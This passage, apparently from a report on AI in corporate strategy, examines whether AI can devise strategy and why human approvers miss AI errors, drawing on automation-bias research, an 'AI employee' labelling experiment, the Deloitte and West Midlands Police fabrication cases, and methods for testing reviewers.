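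By contrast, if the same system shows both firms how to cut $1 million from their energy bills, each saves $1 million whatever the other does. Shared advice can also be useful in strategy, for example when firms benefit from adopting the same technical standard. But it makes mistakes more dangerous. If every manufacturer relies on the same overestimate of demand, they may all expand at once and leave the industry with more factories than it can use.

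Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde expect that, once every firm has good AI predictions, the advantage will go to firms with private data or a distinctive way of framing their problem. This is plausible for predictions, where better information should produce a better answer. It fits less well with the trendslop results, in which more information about the company barely changed the advice. A firm that wants a distinctive strategy may have to frame the problem before it uses AI.

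### Can AI devise a strategy?

The strongest objection to AI-written strategy is that AI cannot come up with new strategies. Felin and Holweg argued in 2024 that strategy depends on forming new causal theories, meaning new explanations of how an action would produce a result. Critics hold that a language model, because it learns from existing text, can recombine familiar patterns but cannot create the theory needed to tell which patterns matter. They add that the relevant data may not exist until someone acts on the theory, and that some business knowledge comes only from practice. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde set out this argument before testing AI against it.

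The second factory, for example, has never sold parts to other manufacturers, so its accounts show no such sales. An engineer might believe that the factory's real strength is its precision and that other firms would pay for it. The firm could test this causal theory by offering parts to one outside customer. An AI system that only extended past sales figures would never generate evidence for or against the theory.

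A language model could still suggest the idea, since many other factories already make parts for outside customers. Many worthwhile strategies are probably like this, new to the firm but already used elsewhere. So even if Felin and Holweg are right about entirely new theories, AI could still propose much of what an ordinary firm needs. Their argument is strongest for firms trying to do something nobody has done before.

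Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde reply that their models beat experienced managers at forecasting the results of ventures that did not exist when the models were trained, which would be surprising if the models could only repeat old patterns. Models that did better on Kickstarter also tended to do better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, but not significantly better on a test of broad factual knowledge, so the forecasts may have required reasoning as well as memory. With only 19 models, though, the comparison is exploratory. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde also accept that Kickstarter, with its standard descriptions and quick results, may not require the kind of theory that critics have in mind.

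Other recent work makes it difficult to argue that AI is incapable of strategic reasoning. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde cite AI systems that discover physical laws and generate new scientific hypotheses. They also report that language models outperformed people in a business simulation by Allen and McDonald (2026) and in an experiment by Sen and colleagues (2026) on finding analogies with the right underlying structure. Gans's model of AI strategists relies on the assumption that people keep a clear advantage in judgement, and these results weaken it. But the simulation had well-defined payoffs, and scientists can usually test a hypothesis by experiment, while a board can rarely test a choice such as closing a factory in that way.

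The critics also need evidence for their view. Famous successes do not show that human strategists are good at forming theories, because people remember the founders whose strange theories succeeded and forget those whose equally strange theories failed. If deep uncertainty makes strategy unpredictable, it also limits managers, whose combined Kickstarter ranking was little better than chance.

To compare people and AI systems fairly, researchers would ask both to diagnose the same firms and propose strategies for them, then choose at random which proposals the firms carried out. The results would take years, and few companies would decide at random whether to close a factory. Such tests are more likely to start with small businesses whose choices are cheaper and easier to reverse.

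## Why human approvers miss errors

When an AI system drafts a strategy paper, the firm relies on the staff who check it and the directors who vote on it to notice mistakes. Psychologists and engineers studied people in similar positions, such as pilots monitoring an autopilot, long before language models existed. They found that people often miss errors they are capable of spotting. But some people do overrule a machine's faulty advice, and others reject good advice.

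### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias, or undue deference to automated advice, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. A director of the two-factory firm makes this error if she votes to convert the second factory because the options paper gives the cost as $9 million, when the engineers' estimate in the appendix is $14 million. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the firm's software searches contracts for penalty clauses, misses the one in a supply contract and reports none, the director may never open that contract.

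Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, distinguished automation bias from complacency. Complacent people monitor a system less than they should, usually because other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias concerns the decision a person makes after receiving the system's advice. The buyer who watches the firm's spare-parts orders is complacent if he stops looking at the screen while he answers suppliers' emails. The director shows automation bias if she reads $14 million in the appendix and still treats $9 million as the cost. The two overlap, since someone who never looks at the contrary evidence will probably follow the advice.

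Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people carried out manual tasks in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. People whose only task was to monitor the engines noticed nearly all the failures.

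A reviewer can miss an error without being complacent. Checking everything a reliable system does would waste time, so a sensible reviewer checks only some of it and occasionally misses something. To judge whether a reviewer was complacent, a firm needs to know roughly how often the system is wrong, how much harm its mistakes do and how long checking takes.

### Why errors get through

Rare errors are hard to find because people stop expecting them. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when targets were rare. Reviewing a document is a different task, but a manager who has reviewed 50 good drafts in a row has a similar reason to stop reading early.

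AI errors are also hard to predict. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A manager checking a colleague's work can concentrate on the difficult parts, but an AI draft may have the cash-flow model right and the number of employees wrong, so the simple parts need checking too.

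Reviewers also have less incentive to check when errors are rare. Bastani and Cachon, whose research is described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, conclude that motivating people to oversee an AI system becomes harder and more expensive as the system becomes more reliable. To see why this might happen, suppose a proper check takes $20 worth of a reviewer's effort, and the firm pays a bonus for each serious error found. If one document in 20 contains such an error and a proper check always finds it, the bonus must be at least $400 to make checking worthwhile. If only one document in 200 contains an error, the bonus must be at least $4,000.

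*Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who weighs the time and effort of checking against the personal benefit, and who may rationally check less than the employer would like. As in Aghion and Tirole's account of why boards investigate less, this involves no psychological bias. In the model, tiny differences in workers' ability to verify AI output can lead to sharply different behaviour. AI makes good verifiers more valuable, while others delegate too much and do worse by the employer's standards, even when the AI has improved their basic success at the task. If workers in firms behave this way, warning them about automation bias will achieve little unless the firm also changes what it rewards.

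Beyond a certain volume, approvers cannot check documents carefully. A manager with 20 hours a month to review 200 documents can give each one six minutes. If AI doubles the number of drafts and the manager's time stays the same, each gets three. AI agents add to the load because they also produce plans, records of their reasoning and messages to other software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents generate this material faster than their users can meaningfully review it. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and offers no new measurements.

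Time pressure changes how people check as well as how much. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people under mental strain rely on quick rules of thumb. Experienced software developers, for instance, may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. A finance manager in a hurry might check only that the columns in an options paper add up, and so miss an unrealistic sales forecast.

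Fluent text misleads people because good writing used to be a reasonable sign of good work. A human author who didn't understand a subject often wrote about it badly, and finding references took effort. Users still treat fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, although both are weak evidence of it when a language model wrote the text. People are also more likely to agree with an AI recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, as most directors do with an options paper.

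Repeated requests for approval lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. An agent might ask a planner 50 times in a day whether it may open a file, and once whether it may send salary data to a supplier. If all 51 requests look the same, the planner may approve the salary request out of habit. She also wants the job finished, and each refusal delays it.

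Careless approvals might also affect later versions of the system. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approval as evidence of success and train the system on it, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would encourage further careless approvals. They have not shown that this feedback loop has occurred.

Shared responsibility can make two reviewers catch fewer errors than one. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 45% of serious errors. Two such reviewers, working independently, would together miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 25%, they will miss 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, slightly more than the 55% one careful reviewer would miss alone. Three colleagues handled the two-factory firm's options paper before it reached the board, and each could assume that the other two had checked the rest. Parasuraman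 and Manzey found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

### The "AI employee" experiment

Some firms now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes managers feel less responsible for checking an agent's work. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, and analysed the results of the 813 who completed an experiment and passed an attention check. Wiles is at Boston University, and her three co-authors are at BCG's research institute.

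Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions, and finance managers received budget documents. Some managers read that the drafts came from an AI tool they used, others that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same whichever source was named.

Across all 813 managers, the draft's supposed author made no significant difference to any of the main results. Only managers whose firms already listed AI agents on organisation or workflow charts, 23% of those surveyed, did worse when they believed that an AI employee had written the draft.

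| Measure, among managers whose firms list AI agents | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined accuracy score | 0.44 | −0.069 | 16% |
| Share of errors caught | 0.37 | −0.071 | 19% |

The combined score also accounts for false alarms, meaning correct passages that a manager marked as errors. The table helps to explain why published accounts of the experiment disagree. Wiles and colleagues report a 16% fall in the combined score. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors. This is probably a slightly different calculation of the share of errors caught, although the paper by Wiles and colleagues does not give the 18% figure.

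Accounts also differ on whom the effect covers. It appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI employees, so the experiment offers no evidence that the label affects managers elsewhere. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports this limit, as does HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which describes a July 2026 version of the paper and gives the same 16%. BCG's summary omits the limit, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, describes the effect as if it applied to everyone who believed an AI employee had written the documents.

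Even within the subgroup, the evidence is fairly weak. If 23% of the 813 managers came from firms that list AI agents, the subgroup contained about 190 people, or just over 60 for each supposed author. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes but not this split, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned the comparison before they saw the results. In the paper's favour, splitting the managers by industry, company size or use of AI did not produce the same pattern.

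The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Some may have checked ALEX-3's work less because an established system seemed more trustworthy, although this would not explain why only managers from firms with AI agents on their charts reacted.

How the managers assigned responsibility supports the researchers' explanation. In the same subgroup, managers who reviewed the AI employee's drafts assigned themselves about nine percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents and the AI system about eight points more. Wiles told HCAMag that someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet normally blames themselves, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe Steve had made the mistake. One manager told the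 researchers that when the firm's agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

Managers in the subgroup were also much more likely to request a further review of the AI employee's work, with the share rising by 22 percentage points from 50% with the AI tool. Matthew Kropp of BCG, a co-author, described this to Rogelberg as "passing the buck". But asking was often the right choice. The experiment paid managers for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for requesting one unnecessarily. The average manager caught well under half. These managers' requests also matched their performance better when they thought an AI employee had written the drafts, so they may have known that they had not checked very well.

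The low detection rate in every group is more worrying than the effect of the label. Managers who believed they were checking an AI tool's drafts caught only 41% of the errors on average, and the other managers caught about the same share. Every document contained errors, and reviewing the documents was the managers' only task. People may catch even fewer errors in an office where most drafts are sound and interruptions are frequent.

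### What a lower detection rate costs

Suppose staff at the two-factory firm review 200 AI-drafted documents a month, and ten of them (5%) contain a serious error. If the staff catch 45% of the errors, an average of 5.5 faulty documents get through. If they catch 18% fewer, their detection rate falls to about 37%, and 6.3 get through. Over a year, the number of faulty documents that get through rises from 66 to about 76.

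If this firm's managers reacted as the subgroup in the experiment did, they would therefore miss about ten more errors a year when the system was called an employee. They would miss 66 a year even without the label, so the firm has more to gain from improving its reviews in general than from avoiding the label.

A better AI system may make reviewers less effective and still reduce the number of errors that get through. If a new model cut the share of faulty documents from 5% to 2%, four documents a month would contain a serious error. Even if staff stopped checking and all four got through, that would be fewer than the present 5.5. This is a serious argument against judging a system by how alert it keeps its reviewers.

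Firms that rely on the average error rate assume that all errors are equally harmful. A wrong salary band in a job description may take an afternoon to correct, while a wrong assumption about future products could lead a firm to close a factory it needs. These firms should at least separate the few documents that guide strategy from the hundreds that don't.

### Two cases of invented material

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review examined a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found that the review cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. One false reference credited a colleague at his university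 with a book Rudge had never heard of.

A corrected version of the review in October 2025 disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. Deloitte did not publicly blame AI for the false references, but language models are known to invent citations. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. If that is true, it suggests that the references did little to support the recommendations.

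Both Deloitte and the department could have checked the references before publication. Looking up each one would have been tedious but easy, and each organisation could have expected the other to do it. Rudge, by contrast, knew the field well enough for one title to make him suspicious.

In the second case, an AI error contributed to an official decision. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided to bar supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa in November. The group relied on an assessment by West Midlands Police, which mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told Members of Parliament that his force had not used AI. In January 2026, he corrected this, saying the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

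Anyone with a list of past fixtures could have found the mistake in a minute. But the advisory group was told about the match in a police assessment, and probably had no reason to suspect that the information came from a language model. This is another example of uncertainty absorption.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found several other inaccuracies in the police's evidence and concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias by favouring information that supported the decision it already preferred. Officers may have accepted the invented match because it fitted their case. Since the assessment had other faults, the group might well have barred the supporters even without the match.

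The two cases show that invented material can pass through more than one organisation without anyone stopping it, even when the facts are easy to verify. They don't show how often such errors get through, because the public learned of them only after outsiders had checked.

### When people overrule the system

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, using a tool that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong. Staff overruled it even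 when this required a supervisor's approval.

The staff could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's history in official records. Handling such calls was also their job. The study is therefore weaker evidence about a director who knows only what is in the options paper.

People can also be too reluctant to follow a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to make forecasts, such as using applications to predict how well business students would do. Participants could then stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or on human ones. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat a human forecaster. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who had made the same mistake.

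A manager who rejects a sound forecast because last month's was wrong has exercised control but made the decision worse. A firm with many overrides may therefore be no better at catching errors than a firm with few.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to look for automation bias among people making public-sector decisions. In the first, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this. It also found that people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about the group a person belonged to, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. They call this problem selective adherence.

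In their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no automation bias, and no selective adherence either. They ran it shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

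If people follow a human expert's bad advice as readily as an algorithm's, what looks like automation bias may be a tendency to defer too much to advice in general. The full sample in the AI-employee experiment fits this view, because managers missed most of the errors whether they thought a person or a machine had made them. The distinction matters less to a firm that wants to stop errors than to a psychologist, although AI can supply far more advice than human experts can.

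### Which pattern to expect

Whether approvers catch a mistake seems to depend first on what they know independently of the system. The hotline staff knew what the caller had alleged, and Rudge knew what his colleague had written. A former engineer on the two-factory board might notice that $9 million is low for a conversion, while a director from a marketing background would have nothing to compare it with. Long reliance on AI may reduce this knowledge.

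People are most likely to distrust a system when they can see its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the model's forecasts alongside the actual results, so participants knew when it had been wrong. A buyer who finds the warehouse full of unwanted parts gets similar feedback about the ordering system and may start to cancel good orders. Directors seldom get such feedback about a strategy, so a poor recommendation may not reduce their confidence in the system.

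Selective adherence is likely when people already have a view about the answer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied stereotypes about groups of people, so applying their result to business preferences is a guess, though the police case suggests it is a reasonable one. A director who has long wanted to close the second factory may accept the paper's figures for closure at a glance and spend an hour looking for faults in the figures for conversion. Another director may do the reverse. A board whose members disagree may therefore find more errors than any one member would alone, if they all read the paper.

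## How to make human review work and test it

Reviewers miss errors partly because of how firms arrange their work. A firm can change when reviewers see the AI system's answer, what they have to write down, how many drafts they handle and who is responsible for the result. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance (accepting wrong AI output) into two kinds. Some make people weigh the evidence themselves, while others explain the system or show how certain its output is. The first kind has worked better so far, but people tend to find it more trouble.

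### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A firm can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI system's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with two other "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt quick judgement and make people think. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

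Participants answered alone in one arrangement and saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation, in others. In the forcing designs, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

| Participants who | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
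| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI did better still. They made no difference to the overall result. The averages imply that participants in the forcing designs were right in about 67% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who only saw explanations, so the designs probably also made people doubt some good advice. Both groups did worse than the AI alone.

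The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found these designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a firm that lets staff choose their favourite review screen may end up with a poor one. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy demanding thinking.

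Online workers guessing about meals have little reason to take care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker or no evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. The forcing designs might therefore have less over-reliance to correct in a finance department than in the meal experiment.

Even people who have recorded a judgement move a long way towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate alone and then saw the AI's. Their final estimates gave the two roughly equal weight, whether the AI's figure was better or worse than their own, and the AI's pull seemed to grow under time pressure. Participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) made forecasts and then put a weight of about 0.65 on a recommendation from a company's AI system,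 leaving 0.35 for their own view. (The 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79.)

Suppose a director of the two-factory firm thinks converting the second factory will cost $12 million, and the estimate in the options paper is $9 million. With those weights, her new estimate is 0.35 × 12 + 0.65 × 9, or about $10 million. That is below the $11 million at which closing becomes the better choice over five years, so reading the paper has changed her answer. Because she wrote down her own estimate, her colleagues can at least see the change and ask her why she made it.

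Directors need the accounts and the engineers' estimate before the options paper if they are to form a judgement first. This takes time, and a director who has written down her view may defend it too stubbornly. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests forming a judgement first when the work is not urgent. Decisions to close a factory are usually not urgent.

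### Reasons for saying yes

If reviewers have to give a reason only when they reject a draft, approving it is less work. A firm can remove this difference by requiring a reason for approvals too.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether people review AI suggestions better when they must write a reason for each decision. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave eight suggestions to each of 129 students who had written short proposals for analysing data. Four of the eight were deliberately flawed. One of these drew on an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, compared with 41% for students who also had to write a reason. The students who wrote reasons accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% for the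 other group, so the requirement did not simply make them reject more suggestions of every kind.

This result is more encouraging than the meal experiment's, because the students became better at telling good advice from bad. But many of their reasons were superficial, and they still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. They also knew the proposals well because they had just written them, whereas a director may know little about the factory in the options paper.

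Writing reasons for 500 approvals, at one minute each, would also take more than eight hours. Reviewers with that workload will probably start pasting in stock phrases or asking an AI system to write the reasons, so the requirement suits a few important decisions better than a long queue of small ones.

### Rival options and an assigned opponent

Reviewers may hesitate to reject a proposal when they have no alternative to it. Showing them a rival option gives them something to compare it with. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that explaining why the AI chose one option over a plausible alternative reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments.

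However, several options can share one mistake. The simulated AI in the meal experiment listed four replacements each time, but when it misread the picture, all four replaced the wrong ingredient. Similarly, closing, keeping and converting the factory may all assume that the firm will go on selling its present products. A useful rival option starts from a different assumption, and someone has to develop it. Asking several AI systems takes less work, but people may feel pressure to conform if the systems agree, a problem that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) investigates.

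A board can also assign one director to argue against the draft, which gives her permission to object and a reason to read closely. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who asked individuals to question AI plans but did not appoint an opponent. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks, such as tidying up council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither.

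In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered what-if questions, but neither group differed clearly from participants who got no extra questions. In one of the models that allowed for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than getting no extra questions. The experiment therefore gives little support for using either kind of question.

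A person assigned to argue the opposing case might work better than an on-screen prompt, because colleagues have to answer her. But they might discount her objections because they know it is her job to make them. The firm could rotate the role and ask her at the end which of her objections she believes.

### Workload and responsibility

These designs will not help a reviewer who has too little time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on what the system was known to do badly. The study reports the experts' impressions and does not show which approach caught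 the most errors.

In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts that reported revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and could look up individual lines in their published accounts. It caught none of the planted errors without lookups, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The results give an idea of what a person can miss in a hurried check, because a wrong revenue figure looks no different from a right one until someone opens the accounts.

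Limiting how many reviews each person does protects the time for such checks. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a manager with 20 hours a month can do 120. A firm with 200 documents a month must pay for another reviewer or decide which 80 to leave unchecked. The limit will achieve little if the firm also rewards speed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

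Naming one accountable person is meant to stop reviewers from relying on each other. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process and found two official overseers, each of whom might leave the work to the other. A firm can keep two reviewers and still name one person who answers for the decision. The EDPS describes having two people assess a case at the same time without seeing each other's conclusions. This keeps their judgements independent but doubles the work.

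The named person also needs the power to override the system. In Poland, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers at public job centres could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Making one of those advisers accountable would only have given the managers someone to blame. The case for naming a person rests on examples like this and on reasoning about incentives. None of these researchers compared error rates with and without a named person.

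### Why explanations often fail

Explaining an AI system's answers may not help reviewers catch its errors. In the meal experiment, participants who saw explanations found the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, far less often than people working alone. The explanations gave figures for carbohydrates and flavour, which did not help people who had not noticed that the AI had misread the picture.

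People often take an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or consistent. Short explanations can also mislead. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

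According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations prevent blind acceptance of advice only if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Suppose the options paper includes this explanation: "conversion is cheaper because it uses the existing power supply". This sounds sensible but doesn't help a director find out whether the power supply is adequate. A link to the page where the engineers say nobody has inspected it would let her find the problem in a minute.

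Having people work with the system's explanation may also help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved predictions of diabetes. The evidence on showing the system's confidence is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing it helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice, but Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between explanations with and without it.

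### What an override rate hides

Firms can easily count overrides, but the count is a poor measure of the quality of review. In Spain, police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. As the EDPS points out, this high rate might reflect justified trust or a lack of independent judgement.

Two other measures separate these possibilities. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct proposals that she rejects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) makes the same distinction between "corrective" and "detrimental" overrides. If w is the share of proposals that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, then

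override rate = wc + (1 − w)f

Very different reviewers can therefore have the same override rate. Suppose Anna and Ben review the same 500 proposals, 20 of which are wrong, and each overrides 20 of the 500.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong proposals rejected (catch rate) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Correct proposals rejected (false rejection rate) | 4 of 480 (0.8%) | 18 of 480 (3.8%) |
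| Wrong proposals approved | 4 | 18 |

Anna makes eight mistakes and Ben makes 36. If the firm had approved everything without a reviewer, it would have made 20, so Ben's review nearly doubles the number of mistakes. Someone who rejected 20 proposals at random would catch an average of 0.8 wrong ones, and Ben does only a little better.

Whether Ben is worse than no reviewer also depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong approval costs $1,000 and a false rejection costs $50. Approving everything would cost $20,000, Ben's mistakes would cost $18,900 and Anna's would cost $4,200. Ben would save the firm $1,100, which may be less than what it pays him for the time.

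The firm needs both measures because either one alone is easy to satisfy. A reviewer can get a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting any correct proposal by approving everything. A target for overrides would be worse than either measure, since Ben could meet it by rejecting more proposals at random.

Recording reviewers' first judgements can also show the firm how well they use the AI's advice. If a reviewer's first judgement matches the AI's, the firm can't tell from her approval whether she relied on it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. The firm can learn more from cases where she disagreed at first. If she usually changes her mind when the AI is right and keeps her own judgement when it is wrong, she is using its advice well.

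### Planting errors

To calculate these rates, the firm has to know which proposals are wrong. It can have someone thoroughly recheck a sample, or it can plant errors itself. Security staff who screen bags by X-ray are already tested this way. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately displays whether the screener spotted them.

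Invoices suit this method well. The two-factory firm knows from its contracts what each part should cost, so it can raise a price on a copy of an invoice, send the copy for approval and see the result the same day. It must withdraw the copy before anyone pays it. It should also read the reviewer's reason, because a reviewer who rejects the copy over a misspelt address has not caught the wrong price.

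Twenty planted errors are enough to show that Anna catches more than Ben. The 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 56% to 94%, and for his from about 1% to 32%. Twenty errors are too few, however, to distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 70%.

Planted errors can also make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are. People search harder when they expect to find something, so if a firm plants many errors, its reviewers may pay more attention than they would without them. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than the system's own. The firm can limit these problems by keeping planted errors rare and basing them on mistakes the system has made, but it will then need longer to collect enough results. It should tell staff that tests take place, but not when, or they may reasonably feel that their employer is trying to trick them.

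### Testing approval of a strategy

The method works much less well for strategy. Nobody can plant a wrong decision about the second factory to test the directors, because nobody knows in time which decision is wrong. Someone could plant a wrong figure in a draft of the options paper and correct it before the vote, but this would test only whether directors check figures.

The firm can test whether the people who approve a strategy understand it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that accountability in academic peer review depends on whether reviewers understand and can defend the judgements in their reports, and that knowing whether they used AI does not answer that question. The same standard suits a board. Before the vote, the company secretary could ask each director, without looking at the board paper, to give the reasons for the choice, name the options the board would reject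 and say what would change their mind.

A director with a good memory may be able to repeat the paper's reasons and list its options, but memory is less help with the question of what would change her mind. A director who has worked through the figures might say she would prefer closure if the conversion cost more than $11 million, or if the firm needed its money back within three years. One who has read only the summary is more likely to say she would reconsider if circumstances changed.

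These answers can't show that the decision is right, but the secretary can record them and return to them later. If the builder quotes $12 million and the director who gave $11 million as her limit does not ask to reopen the decision, the board has reason to doubt that her approval ever depended on the cost.

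## Loss of skill and judgement

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a system takes over the task. Psychologists were studying it in factories and aircraft long before AI could write an options paper. A director who can name the conversion cost that would change her vote has usually worked through similar figures before. If an AI system prepares every paper, she and the planners who advise her get less of this practice and may become worse at checking the system's work.

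### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore has to handle the abnormal cases, which call for more skill than average, but no longer does the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

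In Bainbridge's account, physical skill fades first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. After a long period of only monitoring, the same person may overshoot and may be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own action. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also build this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

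Asking people only to monitor does not avoid the problem. Even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, and they can write readings in a log without noticing what the numbers are. It is also contradictory to install a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, then ask a human to judge whether the computer decided well.

In the two-factory firm, a planner who has written 50 routine papers may have learned which managers understate their costs, and can use that knowledge when the firm must decide whether to leave a market. A planner who has approved 50 AI drafts has had less reason to find this out.

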